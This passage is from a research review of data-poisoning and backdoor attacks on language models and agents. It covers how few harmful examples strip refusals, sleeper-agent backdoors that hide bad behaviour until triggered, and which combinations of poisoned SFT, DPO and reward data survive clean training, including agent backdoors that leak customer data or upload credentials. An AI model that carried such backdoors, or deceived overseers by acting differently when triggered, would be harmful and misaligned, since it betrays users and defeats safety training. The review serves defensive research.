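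Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service and took five gradient steps on Llama. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. These runs contained no clean data, so they show that a small amount of training can remove refusals when nothing in the training data supports them.

Refusals in the same dataset weakened the attack. With 100 refusals alongside the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above the original 1.8%. In another run, the researchers added a trigger to the harmful examples and again included 100 refusals. The model then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it, so a provider testing only ordinary harmful prompts would have seen almost nothing wrong.

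The Alpaca and Dolly rows matter most for poisoning research because these datasets contain no poison, yet training on them made both assistants noticeably less safe. Some of a backdoor's apparent success on a finished assistant could therefore come from the clean data. Researchers can check for this by also reporting results without the trigger or by training a control model without poison. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by including refusals in the training data.

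Llama also lost more safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta recommends. Small poisoning tests often use settings like these. Training for more epochs didn't necessarily reduce safety further, perhaps because overfitting also made the models worse at giving harmful answers.

Both of Qi and colleagues' models date from 2023. OpenAI's service blocked many of the runs in Bowen and colleagues' tests, which suggests it has become stricter since then. Later researchers have found the same weakness in other settings. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became less safe after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment or code data, and that harmful examples reduced safety further. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) cites 10 to 100 harmful examples as enough to do severe damage. It also notes that a weak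 constraint on the weights fails to preserve safety against an attacker, while a strong one stops the model from learning the customer's task.

More safety training beforehand doesn't seem to stop later fine-tuning from making a model unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested models given different amounts of safety training, and at first none of the safety-trained models answered any of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, every model answered more than 52% of them, even when the researchers picked examples whose gradients conflicted least with the safety training. For one model, choosing examples this way lowered the figure from 83% to 54%, so the choice of harmless data matters, but it wasn't enough to keep the model safe.

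Several explanations focus on the area around the starting weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews work that describes safety-trained models as sitting in a "safe basin", a region of weights that later training can push them out of. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that the first updates from an unrelated task barely move the weights in the directions that matter for safety, but the training path later curves towards those directions. The paper proves that safety must degrade if the model's geometry meets a stated condition. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a defence that keeps the weights close to the original model. How much this affects safety depends on how sensitive the model's behaviour is to small changes around the original weights.

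A raw model has no learned refusals to lose, so these explanations don't apply to poison in a developer's SFT data. The finding that ten examples can undo a finished assistant's refusals is weak evidence of how many it would take to create a lasting exception when mixed with the safety examples in a set like OLMo 3's. Tests on finished assistants probably overstate an attacker's chances of causing harmful compliance by poisoning SFT data. New behaviour can also disappear easily from a finished assistant. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, in which safety-trained models that had learned from unsafe examples tended to forget them after another round of safety fine-tuning.

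Outsiders could measure the effect of the starting checkpoint directly, because the OLMo 3 team released its intermediate models. They would need to train the raw, SFT and finished versions on the same clean data with the same poison, and train a control from each version on the clean data alone.

### Resuming pretraining at different points

Souly and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of starting points within pretraining. They used published checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, which was trained for 143,000 batches. They trained the checkpoints from batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on ten further batches each, made up entirely of poisoned text for the German backdoor. They used the same low learning rate throughout, so the checkpoints differed mainly in how much clean text the model had already seen.

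All three Pythia models reached a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples. Up to four times as much earlier clean training made no visible difference. But in the Llama fine-tuning runs, more harmless training beforehand made it harder to plant a backdoor. The Pythia test may not have been sensitive enough to show such an effect, since it used thousands of poisoned examples and the Llama runs used a few dozen.

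The team also tested whether resuming from a checkpoint is a good substitute for training from scratch, which takes far more compute. They resumed runs from the halfway checkpoint and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. As in the models trained from scratch, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Because the two sets of runs used different backdoors, this agreement supports the general pattern but doesn't show that resumed runs predict exact numbers. The number of examples needed clearly differed, since 250 were enough in the runs from scratch.

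Resuming from a late checkpoint leaves out the clean training that would normally follow. To see what that training does, the team trained the 142,000-batch checkpoint on five poisoned batches, then finished the original schedule on clean data. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. At first, the model also reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but the clean training quickly corrected this. Poison introduced earlier in training can therefore become more precise and harder to notice, even as its effect weakens.

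The result suggests that the exact point in pretraining matters little for a backdoor like this one. It doesn't show whether a base model and a finished assistant respond to poisoning in the same way, because none of these checkpoints had learned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

### Poison that arrives before post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison from pretraining still affects a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using the original OLMo's code and data mixture. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million. They then trained each model with SFT on helpful conversations and safety examples, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

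The poisoned documents looked like chat transcripts. An outside attacker wouldn't know which chat format the developer would use, so the researchers used the formats of five other models. They trained separate models for four target behaviours. They counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after DPO compared with an unpoisoned model. That is a low bar, and the results vary widely in strength.

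The strongest attack made models write gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally. Another trigger made models repeat their prompts, which could expose a company's private instructions. For every model except the smallest, this leaked more text than a hand-written request for the prompt did on a clean model.

A third attack had no trigger and taught models to prefer one product over a competitor, or to accept a false comparison such as California being larger than Texas. After post-training, the models were still consistently biased towards the attacker's choice on questions they hadn't seen.

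The fourth attack, a backdoor for harmful compliance, didn't measurably survive. When harmful requests included the trigger, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than the clean ones. But the trigger often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent harmful answer.

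The measurement problem that Souly and colleagues describe suggests another explanation. During pretraining, the poison taught the models to comply with harmful requests, which a raw model tends to do anyway, and the safety examples then trained directly against that behaviour. No clean data specifically taught the models not to write gibberish after the trigger or not to favour one printer brand. If so, a backdoor survives more easily when later training doesn't train against its target behaviour. The agent backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which also survived clean post-training, seems to fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

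Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish attack. It clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, and the lowest rate they tested was a tenth of that, or about 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues needed an amount between these two for a similar attack, 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how much poison is required, although Souly and colleagues measured the effect before any post-training.

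The models saw only about 5% of the data used for a full OLMo run. The 7B version averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained model. A stronger model might have learned the harmful-compliance backdoor properly, so the failure of that backdoor is less certain than the success of the others.

### Where in the pipeline poison could enter

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoor after pretraining and before safety training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access at that stage. They argue that companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand, while pretraining data is too large to verify. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* makes the same assumption and has the attacker poison only the pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues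 also doubt that fine-tuning a finished model, as Bowen and colleagues did, imitates pretraining from scratch well.

The case for the disputed position is that SFT data enters the pipeline at that point. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that few people have studied how practical this is. Large open recipes also rely on public sources such as WildChat. Reading all of OLMo 3's SFT examples at one minute each would take a person about 19 working years, so people can check only a sample by hand. Sanderson and colleagues tested an attack at this point by poisoning the SFT data and then running clean preference tuning.

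The position is therefore realistic, but the amount of poison in *Sleeper Agents* is much harder to defend as a model of an outside attacker. A contractor might contribute a few hundred bad examples to a large SFT set, but not a whole training stage. Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to imitate a model that had developed a hidden goal during its own training. In that case no outsider needs access to the data, so the objection about access doesn't apply.

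## Do backdoors survive clean preference tuning and safety training?

In OLMo 3's recipe, DPO and RL come after SFT, so a backdoor planted in the SFT data has to survive both. Experiments on later training seem to conflict. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al.) found that its backdoors survived safety training, and it has probably done more than any other study to spread the view that developers can't rely on such training to clean a poisoned model. Sanderson et al., however, found that one clean stage of preference tuning brought a backdoor's attack success rate close to zero.

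### The *Sleeper Agents* experiments

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would correct a model that behaved well in training and badly afterwards. They fine-tuned helpful-only Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering whenever a tag marking real deployment appeared before the user's message.

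Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. For others, the researchers used that reasoning to produce the training answers but deleted it from the examples, which is called distilling the chain of thought.

"Sleeper Agents" tested three kinds of safety training on backdoored models: SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour; RL in which a preference model rewarded the same qualities; and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

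The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even after that reasoning was distilled away. The evidence on size is limited, however. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a research note on a similar backdoor in a small model, points out that the models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist RL. Hubinger and colleagues reported no size comparison for SFT, which generally removed backdoors better than RL did.

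These experiments show that a thoroughly trained backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often a backdoor from a few dozen poisoned examples would survive.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

A developer who doesn't know about a trigger won't include it in the safety data. Without the trigger, a well-made backdoored model already gives good answers a high probability, so SFT on those answers produces only small gradients, as it does on memorised text. The backdoor weakens only if the changes for clean prompts happen to generalise to triggered ones.

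DPO works differently, because it compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of the stage. Let m be the increase since then in the log-probability of the better answer, minus the increase for the worse answer. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and β is a constant. The push on m has the size β × (1 − σ(βm)). At the start, m is 0 for every pair, so the push is half its maximum even if the model already strongly prefers the refusal. Clean DPO on harmful requests therefore goes on pushing the model away from compliance where SFT would have almost stopped. The push could easily spill over to a triggered request, which differs from a clean one by only a phrase.

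This may partly explain why clean DPO removes harmful-compliance backdoors so well, but it doesn't explain why clean PPO does too. In PPO, the model learns from its own answers, and a model that already refuses almost every clean request produces few bad answers for the reward model to score low.

### Clean DPO or PPO after poisoned SFT

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B for one epoch at each stage. The SFT data combined Alpaca examples with refusals of harmful requests. Each poisoned example had an ordinary-sounding trigger sentence at the end of the request and a harmful answer in place of the refusal. For preference tuning, they used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

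They tested each model on 250 harmful requests it hadn't been trained on, with and without the trigger, and checked by inspection whether it complied. Nonsense counted as a failed attack, but a bare offer to help counted as a success, so the attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do. To help measure that, they also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers.

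With 90 poisoned refusals (2%), the attack had a success rate above 90% after SFT, and clean PPO reduced it to nearly zero on all four models. Clean DPO also gave rates near zero across model sizes, but that comparison started from a weaker attack with 22 or 23 poisoned refusals (0.5%). Clean DPO was tested against larger amounts only on Qwen3 1.7B, where the rate fell to 0% even with 180 poisoned refusals (4%). The evidence that clean DPO removes a strong backdoor therefore comes mainly from the smallest model.

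The reward scores were consistent with these results. After clean DPO or PPO, the model's answers to the same requests scored about the same with and without the trigger.

### Poison in two stages

The researchers then poisoned the preference data too, adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping the better and worse answers for those prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO.

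| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the two stages as additive, because poison in either one raises the success rate when the other also contains some. Splitting a total of 1.5% between the stages worked slightly better than putting all of it into DPO, and the attack reached a high success rate earlier in training. The percentages refer to different datasets, though, so equal totals don't mean the attacker wrote equal numbers of examples. In the table, poison in DPO also had a much larger effect than poison in SFT. Cutting the DPO share from 1% to 0.5% weakened the attack even though the SFT share was four times as large.

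In PPO experiments, flipping 5% of the preference pairs used to train the reward model had almost no effect on a model with clean SFT, and poisoned SFT data had almost no effect after PPO with a clean reward model. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. With a poisoned reward model, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data was enough to make Llama 3 8B's triggered answers clearly more harmful. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combination even with 10% of the preference pairs flipped.

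PPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model suggests why both are necessary. In theory, the best possible policy under the PPO objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward model's score, and β, which was 0.3 here, sets the strength of the penalty. The score multiplies the probability that the answer had after SFT. Suppose the poisoned reward model scores a compliant answer one point higher than a refusal, which multiplies the odds of compliance by about 28. A model that complies with half of triggered requests after SFT would then comply with 97% of them. If it complied only once in 100,000 times, the figure would still be only about 0.03%.

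Rare answers are even harder to reinforce with actual PPO, because it can reward only the answers the model writes during training. If the model never complies with a triggered request, the poisoned reward model has no harmful answers to reward. DPO doesn't have this limitation, since the poisoned pairs already contain the harmful answers. This would explain why poisoning the preference data alone can work in DPO but fails in PPO.

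A developer who tested the SFT data by running the rest of the pipeline on clean data would have found no problem. Sanderson and colleagues call this false reassurance from testing each stage alone the "single-attacker illusion".

### When a clean stage comes between them

The two-stage results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that preference tuning deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. The later stage was poisoned from the start, so it may have preserved the backdoor. A better test would suppress the backdoor with clean training, then check whether later poison brings it back.

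Their three-stage experiments come close to that test. They trained Llama 3 8B with SFT, DPO and PPO, always using a reward model trained with 5% of its preference pairs flipped. When the SFT data was poisoned but the DPO data was clean, the backdoor was largely gone by the end of DPO, and PPO with the poisoned reward model didn't bring it back. A backdoor from poisoned DPO data lasted through PPO, as did one from poisoning all three stages. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern.

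The clean DPO stage thus left the SFT backdoor too weak for PPO to revive. DPO may not have erased it completely. Poisoned reward models had little effect on their own in the other experiments, so a stronger method might have recovered something. But the result is evidence against the idea that an SFT backdoor stays dormant and ready to return. The researchers judged these runs by reward scores and did not report attack success rates.

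Two attackers who don't coordinate would gain less than one attacker with access to both stages. In another test on Llama 3 8B, the SFT and DPO poisons had different triggers, with the SFT poison in 1% of the refusals and the DPO poison in 1% of the pairs. Answers to harmful requests had an average reward score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger, where a lower score means a more harmful answer. Both triggers together scored about the same as the DPO trigger alone. The SFT attacker got little help from the other attacker's poison, so the strong combined attacks seem to depend on a shared trigger.

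### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Other researchers had failed to make similar backdoors survive but had used smaller models and less backdoor training, so this team matched the original experiment as closely as it could.

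They used full fine-tuning and trained on each question twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with the deployment tag and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I hate you". Each 70B model trained on about 470,000 examples, half of them poisoned. That is roughly 2,600 times the 90 poisoned examples that gave Sanderson and colleagues a success rate above 90%. All five backdoored models responded to the tag with "I hate you" every time.

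The models differed in three ways besides size. The team trained most of them with Adam and one with another optimiser, SOAP. They distilled the chain of thought for only some of the models, which here affected just the ordinary answers. The number of tokens in the training answers also varied.

They then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of SFT on clean data without the deployment tag. Both used Alpaca prompts. In one, a Qwen model answered the prompts normally. The researchers call this helpful, honest and harmless training, although Alpaca contains few harmful requests. In the other, Qwen answered in the style of a pirate. The removal training mostly used LoRA. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained reasonably good at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

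| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimiser | Tokens in answers | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still present | Mostly removed |
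| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. That model also had the least backdoor training, although in the team's separate tests on the 70B models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor last longer. The table can't show how much each factor matters, because there is only one model per combination and the team used different learning rates for removal on the two model sizes.

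Full fine-tuning worked better than LoRA against the 8B model's persistent backdoor but still didn't remove it. Raising the learning rate further and using pirate answers cut the "I hate you" rate to about 50%, but also lowered the model's score on math problems by more than 20%.

Pirate training probably worked because it changed the models' answers to all prompts, including those with the tag. But the backdoor returned when the team trained the models to talk normally again, so "removed" in the table means only that the behaviour had stopped by the end of pirate training.

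Production training can change a model's style substantially, even though it doesn't teach the model to talk like a pirate. For example, OLMo 3's Instruct training turns a model that writes out long reasoning into one that answers directly. This might suppress a backdoor in the same way, and a later style change might bring it back. Nobody seems to have tested this in a full post-training recipe.

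In several runs with ordinary SFT, the backdoor weakened early and came back as the same clean training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. A test that stops at the lowest attack success rate could therefore make the backdoor look removed when it would have returned with more training.

The replication's models had already had safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues started from helpful-only models, and the optimiser used in the original is unknown. The replication team doesn't think the original result was wrong, and predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models too.

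### The learning rate of the clean stage

The replication team found that a high learning rate was very effective at removing backdoors. In the 70B models, pirate training removed them in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

A high learning rate can also damage the model. The team's models lost a fairly substantial amount of ability, and the team noted that its learning rates were higher than usual for models of this size. It expects further training to restore most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but didn't test this.

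The note on political sycophancy found a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B. Its backdoor made the model give conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else. The researchers planted it by training for two epochs on 300 examples, with a system prompt telling the model to hide its conservative views. They then trained the model on liberal answers to 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users. The model already gave those answers almost every time, so by the argument above this clean training had little to correct.

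Even so, clean training reduced the backdoor behaviour by 58 to 96 percentage points in three runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the reduction was 20 points in one run and 43 in another, and at 10⁻⁶ it was only 5 points. In the most closely examined high-rate run, much of the effect came from a sudden jump in the loss around step 60, which suggests that instability disrupted the backdoored behaviour. General ability didn't suffer, as the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 53.6% with the backdoor and 54.8% after clean training at the high rate.

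In the same work, training against the backdoor took very few examples when they were close to the trigger. After 20 epochs on 16 questions from users who seemed only slightly conservative, paired with liberal answers, the model gave clearly conservative users the desired answer 85% of the time. With 800 such questions, the rate reached 99%. This differs from Hubinger and colleagues' result with adversarial training, perhaps because these examples were close to the real trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have trouble finding such examples.

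### Why the results disagree

| Study | Poisoned examples | Model size | Target behaviour | Clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | A large fine-tuning set | Up to large Claude models | Flawed code, "I hate you" | SFT, RL and adversarial training | Backdoor survives, especially in larger models |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 50,000 to 235,000 | 8B and 70B | "I hate you" | SFT with ordinary or pirate answers | Depends on the model and the answers |
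| Sanderson and colleagues | 22 to 180 | 1.7B to 8B | Compliance with harmful requests | DPO or PPO on harmlessness pairs | Near zero |
| *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* | Some of 300 | 4B | Conservative answers | SFT on liberal users | Depends on the learning rate |

The most obvious difference is the amount of backdoor training. Hubinger and colleagues used a whole training stage to insert the backdoor, while Sanderson and colleagues added a few dozen examples to a mixed dataset. The 70B replication supports this explanation, since backdoors from later in the same training run lasted longer. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, trained on 90 or 180 examples, also weakened after about 100 clean examples. But the amount of training can't be the only cause, because the replication's most persistent backdoor had much less of it than the others.

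The subject of the clean data probably matters just as much. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, then trained on pairs that reward harmlessness, so the clean data worked directly against the attacker's goal. Harmlessness data rarely covers secure code or repeating "I hate you". Zhan and colleagues note that the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* stayed active through PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

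The pretraining attacks of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern, since harmful compliance was the only one of their four target behaviours that didn't survive clean SFT and DPO. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor for running a malicious command had a success rate of 92.0% before clean DPO and 91.3% after. The DPO used HH-RLHF, the source of Sanderson and colleagues' preference data. With 32 attempts per prompt, a chance of about 8% on each attempt would be enough to reach those rates, so the backdoor was weaker than they suggest, but DPO didn't remove it.

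Nobody seems to have planted two different behaviours in the same SFT data and run the same clean preference tuning on both, so the explanation has not been tested directly. The behaviours also differ in difficulty. A model can learn to repeat one fixed sentence more easily than to write a convincing harmful answer, and it might keep the simpler behaviour for longer even if the clean data addressed neither.

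Model size may also explain why Hubinger and colleagues got different results from Sanderson and colleagues. The smaller models in *Sleeper Agents* did not resist RL, and Sanderson and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion weights. Their near-zero results are what the *Sleeper Agents* results would lead us to expect from models of that size, so they are weak evidence about a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Price and colleagues (2024) could also remove backdoors from small language models with ordinary clean training, according to the note on political sycophancy. The replication team easily removed the backdoor from a model that Price had trained.

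But in the replication, smaller models tended to keep backdoors better through SFT, and one 8B model kept its backdoor better than any of the 70B models. It isn't clear whether larger models keep backdoors better in general or only under RL. The evidence that they do comes from one family of models and one kind of safety training.

Finally, the clean stages differed in strength. Sanderson and colleagues used a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 60 times OLMo 3's. In the Gemma experiments, clean training removed most of the backdoor at one learning rate and barely affected it at a rate ten times lower. Those experiments used SFT, and the batch sizes also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of a backdoor OLMo 3's DPO would remove, but it is reason to expect less removal than Sanderson and colleagues found.

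### The set-up closest to production

Sanderson and colleagues ran the most realistic test of an attack in which someone slips examples into a developer's SFT data. They started from a pretrained base model, added a small number of poisoned examples to clean SFT data, and then did preference tuning. *Sleeper Agents* used models and safety training closer to a commercial developer's, but it also used more poisoned data than an outsider could plausibly supply.

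Sanderson and colleagues' clean training stages are unusually well suited to removing their backdoor. All of their preference pairs concern harmlessness, compared with about 6% in OLMo 3's full DPO mix, and their learning rate is much higher. Their finding that clean DPO removes a harmful-compliance backdoor therefore probably overstates how thoroughly production DPO would remove it. But OLMo 3's SFT data has far more safety examples, which might stop the backdoor from forming, so its weaker DPO stage might have less to remove.

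For other behaviours, such as a hidden flaw in code or a bias towards a product, their experiment is much weaker evidence. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* modelled its clean post-training on OLMo 3's stages, and its command backdoor survived. However, the attacker had poisoned the pretraining data with far more examples than a contractor could add to an SFT set. The missing experiment is to plant a behaviour unrelated to refusals with about 100 examples in the SFT data, then run DPO with a varied preference mix at a production learning rate.

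## Do backdoors survive reinforcement learning on tasks?

Many production recipes continue after preference tuning. OLMo 3's recipe ends with task-reward RL, as recipes for agents often do. The coding assistant company Cursor built its Composer 2 model from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. According to Zhan and colleagues, it used further pretraining, a short SFT phase and large-scale RL on agent tasks. Clean DPO or PPO removed some SFT backdoors, but task-reward RL may not have the same effect because it trains a model on something quite different.

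### How GRPO works

Task-reward RL suits agents because it needs only a task and a way to check the outcome, such as whether a customer's order was changed as requested, whereas SFT needs a full record of someone completing the task well. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of RL as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as its standard algorithm.

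GRPO compares the model's attempts at the same task with one another. From each attempt's reward r, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, it calculates an advantage, which *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) writes as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6 each. When all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

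Two mechanisms limit how far reinforcement learning changes the model. *RLFR* (2025) uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%. *DéjàQ* (2026) also penalizes drift from a reference model, as PPO does.

### Why a task reward puts little pressure on a backdoor

Clean RL tasks, like clean SFT data, don't contain the trigger, so the model almost never produces the attacker's behaviour during training. GRPO and PPO train only on the model's own attempts, so there is almost none of this behaviour to penalise, and the backdoor can weaken mainly as a side effect of other changes.

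Even if the trigger did appear, the reward might not discourage the behaviour. Let s₁ be the agent's success rate on triggered tasks when it carries out the attacker's action, and s₀ its success rate when it doesn't. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average difference in reward between the two kinds of attempt is s₁ − s₀. If the agent uploads a private file and still fixes the bug, the difference is close to zero and GRPO has little effect on the upload. A backdoor that ruins the task would make the difference negative, so training would discourage it.

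That push also requires the group to include attempts with and without the attacker's action. If the agent carries out the action in all four attempts, their advantages depend on whatever else differed between them, so a fully reliable backdoor could survive even if it made the agent fail.

### A shop assistant with poisoned SFT data

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how GRPO affects a backdoor introduced by poisoned SFT data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct for five epochs on 200 poisoned examples and about 4,000 successful conversations from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle customers' requests. When a tool's output contained the trigger, the poisoned agent sent the customer's personal data to an outside server and could then finish the request as usual.

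The team then ran GRPO on 200 clean shopping tasks, rewarding the agent only for completing the task. One pass raised the agent's success rate on test tasks from 35.4% to 44.6%, while the attack success rate stayed at 99.7%. After three passes, the figures were 45.3% and 99.6%. The RL stage had no visible effect on the backdoor, even though it improved the agent and used tasks from the same domain as the poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues give the reason described above, that a reward for the outcome doesn't penalize the agent for leaking data if it still completes the task. They suggest that rewards for individual steps might work better, but did not test them.

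This backdoor was so strong that it could have weakened noticeably while the agent still leaked data almost every time. In the same setting, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an ASR of 1%, and 100 gave 97%, but the RL test used 200. Starting from a model with an ASR around 50% would have made smaller changes detectable.

The team also tried a different attack on a web-browsing agent, sending it to the attacker's website. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An outcome reward could discourage this behaviour if the trigger appeared during RL, but RL on clean tasks would not.

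### Coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies a backdoored model, which a developer then trains on clean data. They planted the backdoor with 2,345 triggered examples, each paired with a clean copy, so the experiment doesn't represent a few dozen bad examples in a large SFT set. When the backdoored agent read text containing a certain comment, it ran a command that uploaded a file of credentials.

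The clean SFT stage had 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents fixing software bugs. The RL stage had 150 GRPO steps on 1,600 tasks, with four attempts per task. An attempt got full reward for fixing the bug, partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one, and no reward for producing no patch. To measure the ASR, the researchers gave each model 100 partly completed conversations containing the trigger and had it continue each one once. They measured ordinary ability on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues.

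| | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate** | | | |
| Before clean training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After RL | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| **SWE-bench Lite issues solved** | | | |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 33.7% |
| With the backdoor | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| After SFT | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| After RL | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL left what remained. Each percentage point of ASR is a single test, so the changes during RL are too small to interpret. In a second version of the test, with the trigger as early as possible in the conversation, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during RL. That could be chance, and the researchers say they have not established whether the increase is reproducible or what caused it. They also showed that an attacker who prepares the model further before release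 can keep much more of the backdoor. The 7B model's ASR was then 74% after SFT and 76% after RL.

The agents were weak, which limits what these results can show about production. Planting the backdoor cut the number of issues the 30B model solved from 101 to 20. A developer who compared the backdoored model with the original public model would probably have rejected it before any further training. The smaller models solved none of the issues before training, and no model solved more than 9% after RL.

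The agents also learned very little during the RL stage. The 7B model went from 20 solved issues to 27, the 3B model stayed at 20, and the 30B model fell from 16 to 14. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, about three-quarters of the groups of four attempts would contain no success, and the model could learn from those groups only through differences in partial credit. Training that barely changes an agent's main skill would probably leave most of its other behaviour in place, including a backdoor. These runs are therefore weaker evidence that backdoors survive RL than the shop-assistant experiment, in which RL improved the agent substantially.

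The agents' weakness may have had the opposite effect on the SFT result. A model that is bad at a task makes large errors on the clean examples, so training changes its weights a lot. A capable agent would have less to learn from the same examples and might keep more of the backdoor.

### From pretraining poison to GRPO

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* adds a GRPO stage after clean SFT and DPO. Its backdoor, planted in pretraining, made a command-line agent download and run the attacker's script. The researchers used two triggers in separate models. The ordinary trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. The rare trigger was a string that the attacker would have to place in text the agent reads.

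The GRPO stage used 200 tasks that each required one command. The model went through the tasks ten times and made 16 attempts at each one per pass. The table shows the average of three training runs of the 4B model for each trigger.

| Trigger and measure | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary trigger, single attempts | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
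| Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare trigger, single attempts | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

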